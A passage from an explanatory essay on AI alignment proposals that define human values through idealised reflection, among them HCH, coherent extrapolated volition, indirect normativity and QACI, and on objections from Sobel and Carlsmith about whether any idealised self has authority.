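Sobel also suggested that an idealised self might go mad from the difficulty of its choices, or find the actual person so pathetic that it wished her dead. Gwern dismisses these as human weaknesses that an ideal system needn't have. That may be fair, but the long thinker is human, so we should expect her to have human weaknesses. Even if she were cured of them all, Sobel also objects that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do (quoted in Murphy 1999). People treasure a friend partly because they have time for only a few, and someone with endless time might not see the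 point of treasuring one.

Christiano later accepted that we can't assume a person who thinks for a very long time will have good intentions. He wrote that this applies to a human who somehow lives for 10,000 years as much as to HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves.

### What the copies might miss

The copies have an obvious defence against drift, because each one starts with the values Hugh had when he was copied. If earlier copies in a relay begin to recommend something in their notes that would horrify him, the next copy can say so. A person who thinks alone for years can't consult a copy of herself that still has the values she started with.

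But if Hugh was angry with his sister on the morning he was copied, every copy is angry with her, and anger that would have faded within a week can influence every judgment in the tree. The copies also keep any prejudice he would have outgrown, because none of them has time to outgrow it, though they can discuss whether he would have.

They may also divide a judgment that depends on weighing considerations together. Hugh's brother is ill, and years ago Hugh promised their mother to look after him. A copy who considers only the illness may decide that the strangers are sicker. Another, who considers only the promise, may think that a promise to a dead parent matters little. Hugh may think that neither fact is decisive alone but that together they settle the matter. The assembly will miss this unless someone asks about both facts together, and it can hardly ask about every combination, since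 30 considerations can be combined in more than a billion ways.

Some values may develop only as a person lives with them. Someone who has played the cello for ten years may care about it in a way she couldn't have imagined at her first lesson. A copy that has only one day can read what cellists say about it, and that is enough if Tupa is right. If Sobel is right, every report the assembly uses leaves out something that discussion can't supply.

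The assembly can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. Christiano's definition of considered judgment, J = R[J], requires only that Hugh leave J's answers unchanged after consulting J. Suppose Hugh doesn't trust himself about his savings, so he asks J three separate times and takes the majority answer. If J says "strangers" with probability p, then Hugh says "strangers" with probability

3p² − 2p³

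which equals p when p is 0, ½ or 1. So "always the family", "a coin toss" and "always the strangers" all satisfy the definition, although Hugh has put nothing of his own into any of them.

Christiano thought that an answer that corrupted everyone who read it was unlikely to take over completely, since people can answer some questions directly. He hoped the copies could examine their own reasoning closely enough to catch less extreme failures. If they couldn't, he would restrict them to chains of questions that come to an end. That restriction leaves only one solution but doesn't make it good. If the copies at the bottom are all angry with Hugh's sister, their anger will reach the top of the tree.

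### How much time the proposals allow

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky didn't specify a number of years for this process, but he used "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

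Christiano (2012) tried to make a goal of this kind precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that works out what to value, instead of listing the values. Christiano's definition starts from a mathematical model of one human brain, which a brute-force search would find from brain-imaging data. It then places the model in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. The simulated person eventually outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. He can make that number depend on whatever he decides is good.

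The AI only has to make good guesses about how the simulation would turn out, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to state but very hard to compute. It describes the person as reflecting for centuries, but the definition lets him take as long as he likes, copy himself, and turn the process into an assembly. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

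Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, instead use a person who thinks briefly. The interval is the time between the person receiving a computer file containing a question and producing a file with an answer. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define mathematically what it means to find the question file in the physical world, replace it with a different question of the same length, and find the answer that would have followed. Each answer is identified by a signature calculated from its question.

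The first replacement question might be "return a good scoring of actions". The person's answer is a piece of mathematics that takes as inputs everything needed to ask about another interval. So he could reply with a program that passes his notes to himself in a new interval, or one that sends out several questions and combines the answers. He would not remember any earlier interval, because each one begins from the same moment of his life. Leake and Persson don't specify in their formalisation how long an interval lasts.

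| Proposal | Who reflects | Longest unbroken thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity, growing up together | No figure given |
| Indirect normativity | One simulated person, who may create others | As long as he likes |
| Considered judgment | One person consulting his own answers | A few days |
| HCH | Copies of one person | A fixed time, which the designer chooses |
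| QACI | One person, starting afresh for each question | One interval of unspecified length |

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared HCH with coherent extrapolated volition. HCH is easier to describe as a procedure, but its supporters have to argue that it gives the answer a person would reach after long thought. Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition includes that property, but says much less about how to obtain it. QACI is like HCH in this respect. One of its defenders noted that if the people in the interval wanted as many diamonds as possible, the scheme would produce diamonds.

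A critic of indirect normativity argued that no such process can define human values, because we can already describe ways in which it might fail. The simulated community might pressure its members, for instance, or an odd environment might twist them. If we would call that outcome a failure, we must have some idea of the right answer that doesn't come from the process. One defender would let the reflection continue until it has probably converged. That works only if it does converge, and a group can also converge because of social pressure.

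### Is any version of the person privileged?

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that, without strong assumptions about how people's values develop, no idealised version of a person has special authority over her. He imagined a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something the actual Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The actual Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien. In Yudkowsky's terms, galaxy Joe's conclusion is at a long distance from the actual Joe.

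Carlsmith considered three ways to choose the right process of idealisation. One is to look for a process that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it, and the most natural candidate is giving her full information. But she may arrive at different values depending on what she learns first, and if facts can't determine what she should want, having all of them won't settle her inner conflicts.

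We could instead use the process the person actually favours, but Hugh may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about his savings. He may favour a bad process. He could also reasonably reject a method of reflection because it would make him give up something he loves.

Finally, we could use the process the person would favour after idealisation. This is circular, and Carlsmith thought that too many processes would pass the test. If somebody brainwashed Hugh into caring only about paperclips, he might well approve of the brainwashing, because he would judge it by the values it gave him. J = R[J] has the same weakness if Hugh lets J persuade him of anything.

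Carlsmith found that extra checking doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we define Hugh's values as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for 1,000 years. Every step of their reasoning must also satisfy another ten copies who have thought about that step for 1,000 years. If the first ten take 1,000 steps, they use 10,000 years of thinking and their reviewers use ten million. If each group of reviewers also takes 1,000 steps, reviewing those steps takes another ten billion years. Carlsmith could always ask why there shouldn't be 100 copies, or another round of checks. The amount of thinking didn't worry him, since nobody would run this process. But if its result is meant to define what is good for Hugh, any stopping point seems arbitrary.

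Different processes may still agree on a great deal. Carlsmith doubted that many plausible versions of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so he could safely call those things mistakes. One of gwern's readers suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one of Sobel's lives and others recommend another, perhaps neither is better. On this view, if the long thinker and the assembly disagree about Hugh's savings, there may be no fact about what he would conclude on reflection. But if both tell him not to burn the money, he should probably follow their advice.

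Carlsmith concluded that idealised selves are advisers, and that the person has to choose how far to follow each one. This choice partly creates her values, so she can't make it just by predicting what another version of herself would say. Carlsmith imagined a ghostly copy of himself that could go anywhere and take as long as it needed. He trusted this ghost a lot, partly because it wasn't much cleverer than he was. He then imagined letting it make more copies, which could build a civilisation and watch over any member who tried something risky. He would at first be strongly inclined to defer to them, but would trust them less as they became harder to understand.

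By that standard, Hugh doesn't automatically have to obey either the long thinker or the assembly. The long thinker at least remembers being Hugh and can tell him how she came to disagree with him. The assembly's members are still more or less Hugh, but what they produce together may be too complicated for any of them to explain. He could ask both for their reasons and give more weight to the one whose reasons he can follow, but he would then miss anything he could appreciate only after years of thought.

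A common argument for deferring to reflection anyway is that Hugh has nothing to lose. If different ways of reflecting would all lead to the same values, he should follow them, and if they wouldn't, it doesn't matter what he does. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral anti-realism, rejected this argument in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. Someone with no firm views may have little to lose, but someone with convictions might give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. Gloor suggested that such a person could use a conservative process that fills in the details of her values without risking her main convictions. If Hugh is certain that he must keep his promise to his mother, he might let his copies decide how much money his brother needs, but not whether to help him. Carlsmith replied that people who are very unsure of their values might also prefer a conservative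 process, and that such caution may be reasonable in general.
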